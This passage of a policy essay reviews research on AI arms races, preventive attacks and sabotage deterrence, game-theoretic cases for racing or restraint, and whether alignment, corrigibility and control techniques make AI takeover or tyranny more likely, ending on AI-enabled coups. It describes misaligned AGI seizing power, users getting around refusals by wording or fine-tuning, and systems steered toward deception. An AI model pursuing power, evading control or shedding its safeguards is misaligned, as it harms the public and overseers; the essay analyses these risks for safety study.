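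The countermeasures could themselves be dangerous. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, warns that countries would adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Fearon agrees that restoring deterrence could create new dangers. For example, a bomb hidden in a foreign city would be harder to control than one in a silo, and its discovery could start a war.

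Even a partial threat to nuclear forces matters in a crisis, because it gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, the side that strikes first wins with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins. Each can then expect 0.6 from striking first, and no division of the prize gives both that much. In his 1995 article, Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had ever been large enough to rule out every deal, even in July 1914. He thought they mattered because they left fewer acceptable deals, which made it easier for other problems to lead to war. He now considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely, and worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis, each expecting the other to strike.

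### Would a state attack to stop its rival?

Karl Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise their own country's nuclear deterrent has the same motive to attack as one who is right. Fearon's technical arguments would prevent a war only if the frightened government accepted them.

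Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state for doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and leaders might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

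Governments that doubt superintelligence is coming have little reason to attack over it, but the evidence that changed their minds might also convince them that they had only months to act. Their restraint today is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave then.

In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive military action. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

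The earlier arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose the state with the monopoly would win a war now with probability 0.9 at a cost of 0.1, but its chance of winning will fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up. War now is worth 0.80 to the monopolist, while peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The monopolist would also attack from strength, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to fight a rival that may be at least as strong. If nuclear retaliation raised the cost of war to 0.4, however, peace could be worth 0.91 to the monopolist and war only 0.50.

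The newsletter Import AI found a dilemma in a later version of the RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The risk of a preventive attack grows when leaders believe AI will be very powerful. Explaining the technology to them could help them prepare for it, but might also give them a reason to attack. Keeping them ignorant is a poor solution because they might learn the truth suddenly during a crisis.

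China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could follow the Americans closely, let them reach AGI first, and count on using the technology better. This strategy would make espionage valuable and sabotage counterproductive. It would also mean that Chinese leaders did not expect the large, lasting shift in power that the case for preventive war depends on.

Preventive attacks can fall short of full-scale war. Mueller's list includes cyberattacks, sabotage, coercive threats and the assassination of researchers. Some of these require so few resources that a government might try them even with a small chance of success. Attacks on data centres have already happened. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of an existing conflict with the United States.

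### Hasty decisions, misjudged strength and Taiwan

A race could also lead to war by giving people less time to think. Rendall and colleagues worry that faster warfare would tempt governments to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they will not. But the Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed the "dead hand", that partly automated retaliation, and a weaker state that feared a surprise attack might want something similar. An AI system could miss things a person would grasp intuitively, and an enemy might trick it.

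AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not begin by accident. If so, speed matters mostly because it leads people to make worse choices. Requiring a human to approve every launch would then not fully solve the problem, because a president with five minutes to decide might simply approve whatever the system recommended.

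Misjudged strength is an example of what Fearon calls private information. Satellites can count missiles and planes, but nobody can count AI capability that way, and tests of it are imprecise. If each of two states believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and expects to lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, each will demand at least 0.6 of the prize, so no split can satisfy both. States also cannot reveal some advantages without losing them. A state that has secretly broken into its rival's weapons systems cannot prove this, because the rival would then repair them. The rival, unaware of the weakness, may therefore enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided.

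This uncertainty could sometimes encourage caution. Fearon notes that a general who suspects an enemy has penetrated the army's computers will be less confident about starting any complicated operation. Sarah Kreps, in the same RAND collection, thinks the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, which might help governments predict events and understand one another.

Taiwan combines several of these problems. Powell describes commitment problems in which the disputed object affects future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Neither side can safely give way, because conceding would weaken it in the next dispute. Taiwan's chip plants could affect bargaining power in the same way in an AI race. Export controls may add to the danger, because cutting China off from the best chips reduces what it would lose if a war destroyed the plants. AI could also help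 China find and hit American forces early in an invasion. But Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour defenders overall, since attackers have to expose themselves by moving.

### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as a form of deterrence, analogous to mutually assured destruction, in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

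Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have a strong reason to stop any state's bid for AI dominance, because the state could dominate them if it succeeded and endanger them all if it lost control of its AI. Rivals might begin with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally fire missiles at data centres. A government that expected this would see little point in making the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, so they think this form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

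In the worked example, sabotage would prevent the shift in power. The falling state would no longer have to choose between a major war and permanent weakness, because it could stop its rival's project with much smaller losses. The threat of sabotage could also discourage recklessness. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Those officials would have less reason to take that risk if they expected a rival to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

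For deterrence to work, each state must be able to notice a dangerous project in time and tell it apart from ordinary AI development. It must also have an attack that would stop the project. Its rival must believe that the state would use this attack, but would leave it alone if it held back. If an attack does happen, the state that was hit must accept the loss without starting a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, develop better cyberweapons for disabling AI projects, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also propose inspections, which could show that a project was harmless.

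Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but satellites that can spot a huge data centre cannot show what its chips are doing. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, does not expect outside observation alone to distinguish civilian from military use, though he has some hope for monitoring devices built into the hardware. IAPS argues that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the leap to superintelligence took months or years. A breakthrough in algorithms could catch China unawares, though IAPS would find that surprising given the steady progress so far.

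States also have no obvious moment to act, because AI improves in many small steps, each of which may seem too minor to justify an attack. A state therefore risks either waiting too long for proof or sabotaging a harmless project on suspicion. States can reduce this problem by agreeing on limits in advance, but they would then need much of the monitoring that an arms-control treaty requires.

Sabotage may only delay a project, because the engineers would keep their knowledge and might have copies of the system elsewhere. If each attack delayed the project by a year and carried a 5 per cent chance of causing a major war, ten years of delay would carry about a 40 per cent chance. MAIM would do much better if, as its supporters hope, a single credible threat made attacks unnecessary.

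Escalation is hard to control partly because the victim may not know who attacked it. Mueller notes that covert attacks weaken any threat of punishment. A government that blamed the wrong rival could start a new conflict, and one that correctly identified the attacker might strike the attacker's data centres, then its power grid. If governments publish a ladder of responses, each side can see what the other says it will do, but publication cannot force a humiliated government to stop at the milder responses.

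MAIM also depends on both sides staying vulnerable, but each has good reasons to protect its own data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled forces. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

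Resilience discourages attacks by making them less likely to work. But if only the leading state's project became safe from sabotage, a frightened rival might attack before the protection was complete, or turn to more destructive weapons. Resilience is safest when the rival can also protect itself against whatever the project produces, or has some assurance about how the leading state will use it. MAIM looks better if nobody can provide that assurance and limited attacks are unlikely to escalate.

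### How smaller wars could add to the danger

Actors other than great powers can also start a crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) examines wars that are not fought between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

A great-power war could come about directly if a smaller war breaks out, great powers join on opposing sides, their involvement escalates, and attempts to calm the situation fail. Multiplying the number of smaller wars by the rate of each later step gives an estimate of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 60 smaller wars in a decade. Great powers take opposing sides in 10 per cent of them, 5 per cent of those escalate dangerously, and diplomats calm 90 per cent of the escalations. The expected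 number of great-power wars is then 60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.03, or roughly a 3 per cent chance of one. If diplomats succeeded only 80 per cent of the time, the chance would roughly double.

Kempkey and her co-authors think AI could cause this kind of decline. By their count, no Cold War proxy conflict grew into a great-power war, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. They credit direct communication between the superpowers, decisions that took hours instead of minutes, and a shared understanding of nuclear limits. Autonomous weapons could leave less time for decisions, and fake videos could make it harder to establish what had happened. Smaller wars also let the great powers test military AI and see what their rivals can do, which could speed up an arms race. But AI could also help verify facts and manage crises.

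They judge that an increase in smaller wars would probably make a great-power war more likely, but they do not estimate by how much. They also do not estimate the risk of great-power war from other causes, so they cannot say how much of the total risk comes from smaller wars.

The link to terrorism is partly documented. People learn practical skills in wars that a manual or a chatbot could not teach them. Recorded drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and investigators have looked into reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. Those reports came after the rise, so they do not explain it, and so far human skill has spread rather than knowledge of AI.

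The link to AI takeover is the most speculative, and the paper gives no numerical model for it. A government losing a war might deploy AI systems before they are safe. A state whose institutions are collapsing might use AI in place of missing officials and officers, giving a misaligned system more information and power. In the confusion of war, people might also not notice a system pursuing its own goals. All of this requires smaller states or armed groups to obtain AI capable enough to escape control, and to value speed more than weapons that reliably follow orders.

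## Is it safer to win the race or not to run it?

A government could accept that racing for superintelligence risks war and still decide to race, if it thought losing to a dictatorship would be worse. Supporters of racing argue that a democracy with a long lead could slow down near the end to take more care. Opponents reply that racing makes both war and AI takeover more likely, and may not protect democracy.

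### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He argued that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it, and that China could still develop it first. He feared that superintelligence would let totalitarian rule endure. Katzke and Futerman quote his hope that an American victory would let "radically different values" flourish.

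Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues quote his suggestion that the United States could "cash in" parts of its lead by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. If the United States were 18 months ahead of China, it could stop for a year to fix a dangerous system and still finish first. With a lead of three months, it might have to choose between fixing the system and winning. Aschenbrenner expected that Washington could eventually use its strength to negotiate and oversee an international safety regime.

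In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but set out the case for it. Its supporters have to believe that someone can build AGI soon and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. They also have to believe that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that at least one rival is racing or probably will. Supporters can add that AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so getting it sooner is better. They can also argue that alignment researchers need very capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI down would slow safety work too.

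If all of this is true, a democracy that holds back may let a dictatorship rule the world, possibly forever. Supporters only have to think that the American government would probably use its power less badly than a dictatorship would, even if they don't consider it especially virtuous.

### What Amodei fears, and what he would forbid

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants democracies to lead, but he worries about what they might do with it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates Amodei's main essay on the dangers to 26 January 2026 and recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings.

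In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears in about 2027. He asks what another state's national security adviser should worry about, and lists five concerns without treating great-power war as a separate one. The new country might have hostile goals of its own, help terrorists, serve a dictator, put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world too fast for anyone to adapt.

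Amodei is more concerned about powerful actors using AI to seize power than about small groups using it for destruction, though he does not rank all five of his worries. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first among these powerful actors, because China combines advanced AI with autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, followed by other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He considers AI takeover a real risk but rejects the view that theory alone shows it is inevitable or even probable.

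Amodei is also less confident than Fearon that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind. He suggests that AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also succumb to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment for a nuclear response. A balance between several AI powers would not satisfy him either, because each could still repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most people might then be no freer than under a single permanent regime.

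Amodei acknowledges that reducing one of these dangers can worsen another. Building AI carefully takes time that democracies may need to stay ahead of autocracies. The AI tools that protect a democracy from foreign dictators could also help its own government become tyrannical. Overreacting to the threat of AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

His main answer is to slow China down. He thinks stopping AI altogether is impossible, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. But China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and he wants democracies to stop selling it chips and the machines that make them. Democracies could then use the extra time to build AI more carefully.

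Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips, defend one another with AI and gradually admit any country that met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression. Within democracies, he wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models for dangers such as loss of control, and governments to have the power to block unsafe ones. In January he had favoured starting with rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices.

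He would also limit what democratic governments may do with AI:

- In *The Adolescence of Technology* he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people.
- He accepts fully autonomous weapons for defence against foreign enemies, but would ban their use at home, including by the police.
- He wants courts or a legal review panel to be able to switch such weapons off, or the weapons themselves to recognise legitimate authority, so that a handful of people could not command a drone army alone.
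- People facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government uses against them.

These limits address a weakness in Aschenbrenner's case, which relies on the good character of American institutions. But a government could repeal them, and some would be hard to enforce against officials who already controlled the most capable AI. Amodei's plan also does little to reassure a rival. If Chinese leaders believed his comparison with the Marines, they would have a strong motive to launch a preventive attack of the kind discussed earlier.

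The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports Amodei's chip controls but doubts that Amodei's adversarial view of China will lead anywhere good. He also thinks Amodei essentially commits himself to racing. This is only partly true by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, which says that racers avoid slowing themselves down and try to slow their rivals. Amodei clearly favours slowing China, but mandatory testing could also slow American companies.

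### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They start there because these beliefs make racing attractive, and they argue that anyone who holds them should expect a race to be disastrous.

They find only three ways that the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have little reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but it would struggle to hide the data centres, energy use and supply chains. China might hold off from war because it expected to win the race, but it would only expect this if the race were very close.

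A close race would leave no time for the extra safety work that supporters of racing promise. A long lead would provide the time, but it would also give China a reason to attack. The lead will not last if China can steal American research, but preventing the theft would make an attack more tempting.

If AI could give the winner a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be more likely. Rivals could copy or interrupt a project that improved gradually, so a decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in ability. Safety methods that worked before the jump might fail after it, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. If they lost control of the system, it would by assumption be able to defeat any army.

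Even if the system obeyed its owners, they would be as dominant at home as abroad, and democracy would depend on their goodwill.

Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers. If a country had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each barrier it reached, its chance of getting past all three would be about 51 per cent. A supporter of racing will ask how that compares with the chance of a good outcome if the country holds back.

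The trap is also easier to escape for someone who is unsure what China believes. China might not understand the stakes today but understand them in two years, and an American head start could then look like a sensible precaution. But a large American project might be what makes China pay attention.

### More risks and a smaller prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that alignment would remove only one of several risks. They list five ways that AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to AI. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent. Solving alignment would reduce this only to about 19 per cent.

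The other four risks depend partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to change. Faster AI progress might help with the technical work, but it can't make legislatures deliberate as fast as AI advances.

They also doubt that racing helps safety research. Much of this research tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the answer is yes. Doubling the speed of development also halves the time researchers have with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. This is a good reply to the claim that safety researchers need advanced systems, because they also need time to study them. Amodei could answer that a long lead would allow developers to stop, but this depends on the lead being real and the leader being willing to give up some of it.

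Winning the race may also bring less power than supporters think. A small lead might not be enough for dominance, and rivals could steal the leading system. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' defences at only level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the most capable state attackers. An intelligence explosion could produce a much larger lead, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, and with it any benefit from winning.

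Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could lose, because racing might push China into a contest it would otherwise have avoided, and China might win. They also question what Aschenbrenner expected to happen after an American victory. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either pressure Beijing into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its power this way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Amodei is somewhat more positive, and welcomes an executive order as an incremental step towards a greater role for government.

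### When restraint pays

Many supporters of racing see it as an unfortunate necessity. In game theory, their view corresponds to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too.

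The two games differ only in which of the top two outcomes a country prefers. Higher numbers below mean the country values that outcome more.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. In the trust dilemma, the expected values are:

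- Holding back: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Suppose the rival holds back with probability p. In a stag hunt, holding back is worth 1 + 3p and racing is worth 2 + p, so holding back is better when p is above 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 1 + 2p and racing is worth 2 + 2p, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of p.

A trust dilemma can still end in a race, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, even though both do best when both hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.) With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will.

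Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race, unless the rival is certain to hold back |
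| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hold back if p is above 1/3 |

Only the last step gives a country a reason to hold back. At the third stage, racing is never worse than holding back, and the two tie if the rival is certain to hold back. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how valuable cooperation is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but those numbers determine how much a country must trust its rival before it should hold back.

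They may also understate their case. They count the extra danger only when both countries race, but a country racing alone could still lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. Lowering the value of racing alone to reflect these risks could produce a trust dilemma even without counting any benefits of cooperation.

The choice between the two games depends on how risky it is to race alone. Suppose someone values a safe victory at 10, mutual restraint at 7 and a disaster at 0. They should prefer racing alone if they think it has more than a 70 per cent chance of ending safely. Amodei and his critics could want the same future and still be playing different games, because they disagree about that chance.

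A trust dilemma needs less policing than a prisoner's dilemma because each side mainly needs reassurance. Inspections have often been a problem in arms control because they may reveal military secrets as well as compliance. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to check than most AI because it would need enormous data centres and no economy yet depends on it. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train it with less computing power or across many sites. Developing superintelligence may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary business, since companies such as Anthropic are already trying to build extremely capable general AI to sell.

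Inspections can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if they catch cheating early. If a country raced alone for a fraction t of the period before its rival noticed and joined in, it would get 4t + 2(1 − t). When t is below one half, that is less than the 3 it would get from lasting restraint. This argument fails if the cheating country can win outright before anyone notices.

Chip controls could support restraint as well as racing. A rival without good chips would take longer to exploit its opponent's restraint, so holding back alone would be less dangerous. If this raised the value of holding back alone from 1 to 1.75 in the first trust dilemma above, the United States would need only a 20 per cent chance of Chinese restraint to hold back. But the controls could also convince China that the United States is racing, which would make Chinese restraint less likely.

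### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They add that its leaders do not publicly talk or act as if they were trying to beat the United States to it, and that there is much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download.

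However, Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Public evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese project, although Katzke and Futerman's doubts about whether one could be hidden apply to China too.

A country can be close behind without racing for superintelligence. Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI capabilities and thinks it is the country most likely to move ahead. He says American chip controls have contributed greatly to the present lead, but a lead in chips does not guarantee an equal lead in AI. A rival can also catch up by imitation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention accusations that developers have trained systems on the answers of a competitor's model. If the real gap is only a few months, the United States cannot yet slow down for long to work on safety without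 losing its lead.

Each government's beliefs about the other matter as much as the gap. In the first trust dilemma above, a Chinese government that saw a 60 per cent chance of American restraint would hold back. If American speeches about winning lowered that to 40 per cent, it would race, which would then seem to prove the speeches right. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is unlikely to have made China expect more restraint. They also note that his government has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which a government determined to race would not do.

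Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country's own choices affect what its rival does. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would still be useful if China raced anyway, since nobody benefits when a rival loses control of its AI.

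### Leaders may not want what citizens want

The analysis so far assumes that each country has a single set of preferences, but the people who decide whether to race may gain more from winning than everyone else. A leader who won might dominate politics at home as well as abroad. If this raised the leader's value for racing alone from 3 to 5, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The leader would then want to race even if sure that the other side would hold back, although citizens would still prefer restraint. Reassurance would not be enough, and an agreement would need penalties or strong domestic checks on the leader.

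Companies have interests too. Amodei himself says the trillions of dollars at stake make AI very hard to restrain. The Decoder reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Rendall and colleagues say much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who would not profit from a race, though they don't prove that the threat is false.

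Leaders may also care more about their state than about humanity. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds the technology. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that treats these outcomes as equally bad will build superintelligence, since 10 per cent is less than 20. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

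How much worse than Chinese dominance extinction would have to be to justify holding back depends on how careful China is. If China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, American restraint would carry a 2 per cent risk of extinction and an 18 per cent risk of Chinese dominance, assuming loss of control means extinction. If extinction is k times as bad as Chinese dominance, the expected harm is 10k from building and 2k + 18 from holding back, so holding back is better if k is above 2.25. Someone who expects Chinese rule to soften within a few generations would probably put k far above this, whereas someone who expects it to last forever might not.

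If China had a 50 per cent chance of losing control of any superintelligence it built, American restraint would carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a 10 per cent risk of Chinese dominance. Building would then be better for any value of k, as long as restraint had no effect on China. But if restraint and an agreement cut China's chance of building superintelligence from 20 to 8 per cent, holding back would be better even for a leader who thought Chinese dominance as bad as extinction.

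## Do measures against AI takeover make tyranny easier?

A government that decided not to race would still need to keep AI systems from escaping human control. Alignment research makes a system more likely to do what its developers want. Central control reduces the number of groups that could build a dangerous system. But both could help someone who wanted to rule the world.

### The dilemma of alignment

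In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) imagine an AGI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people and could dominate humanity if it tried. Such an AGI may take over for its own purposes if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, its designers or users could tell it to dominate everyone else.

The argument that misaligned AGI is dangerous depends on the claim that power and resources help with almost any goal. One objection is that moderate power may serve most goals about as well as total power, with less effort. Another is that an AGI might act on a collection of situation-specific habits instead of relentlessly pursuing one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a vastly superior system could gain total power with little effort, and that total power would help with many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure. They also expect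 an AGI to be able to plan, and point out that habits learned in training could include seeking power. They do not think this proves that a misaligned AGI would take over, but its unpredictable goals would still make it dangerous, as superintelligent aliens would be if they were on their way to Earth and nobody could predict what they wanted.

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so it would also obey operators who wanted to subjugate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think he is right to worry, but that this definition of alignment does not establish the danger by itself, for three reasons.

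- Developers could align a system with everyone whose interests matter morally, so that it would have no reason to disregard anybody.
- Alignment comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to take over, but too unreliable for a dictator to use in a long and complicated plot. Partial alignment could also be the worst of both worlds, if the system would carry out a single catastrophic order and might still take over later.
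- A system can be aligned with what people want now, or with whatever they come to want later. Suppose a government trains an AI system to run elections, and a later president orders it to cancel one. A system with the original goals would refuse, whereas one that keeps up with its operators' wishes would obey.

The first system would also be harder to correct if its original goals turned out to be wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore describe a trade-off whose size researchers have to investigate for each technique. They do not think this trade-off makes alignment a mistake.

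Suppose that without alignment research there is a 20 per cent chance of AI takeover and a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and that the research cuts the first to 5 per cent but raises the second to 8 per cent. The total risk falls from 22 to 13 per cent, and the research is worth doing unless tyranny is more than 2.5 times as bad as AI takeover. But someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should prefer a technique that cuts the risk of takeover only to 8 per cent and leaves the risk of tyranny at 2 per cent, because the total risk would then be 10 per cent.

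### Which techniques help a would-be tyrant?

Developers often align AI systems by rewarding the behaviour that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and developers train it to give more answers like the preferred ones. In constitutional AI, another AI system compares the answers, guided by written principles. Both methods usually aim to make a system helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around these refusals with clever wording, and a small amount of further training can remove them. The inventors of constitutional AI warned that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

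In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns in a system's internal activity that correspond to something like honesty or power-seeking, and then strengthen or weaken them. The same method can make a system more honest or more deceptive.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that both approaches plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by making powerful systems easier to direct. They are more hopeful about robustness research, which is meant to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, and about AI control, which is meant to prevent harm even if a system is misaligned. Their judgements are tentative, and the table is based on the assumption that each technique works as intended.

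| Technique | AI takeover | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human or AI feedback | Less likely | More likely, though harmlessness training helps |
| Representation engineering | Less likely | More likely: it allows precise control for any purpose |
| Robustness research | Less likely, if the system's goals are good | Less likely: the system is harder to trick |
| AI control | Less likely | Possibly less likely, if it includes checks on who is using the system and how |

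Misuse includes much more than tyranny. A terrorist who tricks a public chatbot into helping with a biological weapon might kill millions of people, but would be unlikely to rule the world. A would-be tyrant is more likely to control how a system is trained, or to be able to coerce the people who do. Representation engineering requires access to a system's internals, so it is little help to an ordinary terrorist unless the developer publishes the system or someone steals it. It could help a company executive or a head of state much more. Harmlessness training restrains customers but not developers, who can train it away.

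The conflict is especially sharp for corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown. Corrigibility lets people fix a system with bad goals, but it would also let a tyrant give a system bad goals. An AGI with the stable goal of resisting misuse might be very hard to turn against the public, but its developers might be unable to fix mistakes in its other goals.

A possible compromise is to let an AI system refuse tasks but never resist being switched off or retrained. Such a system would refuse to help a president cancel an election but would not sabotage engineers who came to replace it. A tyrant would have to retrain the system first, which takes time and the help of skilled people who might object. The compromise would not stop a tyrant who already had those people's loyalty.

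Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find fewer conflicts among social and political measures. Reducing competition gives developers more time for every kind of safety work. Independent testing before release, legal liability for harm and checks on who rents large amounts of computing power could each lower one risk, and there is no obvious reason they would raise the other. Publishing powerful models is harder to judge, because it lets outsiders study the models' safety and keeps power dispersed, but also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

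These measures are promising partly because misuse depends so much on people's motives and circumstances. They would do less against a sudden takeover by a system that society was already too weak to stop. They also usually need a government to run them, and a bad government could use the list of everyone who rents computing power to find its opponents. Giving such a government that list seems much less risky than giving it a single obedient AGI.

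### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. These can be combined.

In the first, already described, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. The leader might justify this officially by saying that the AI systems are cheaper and better.

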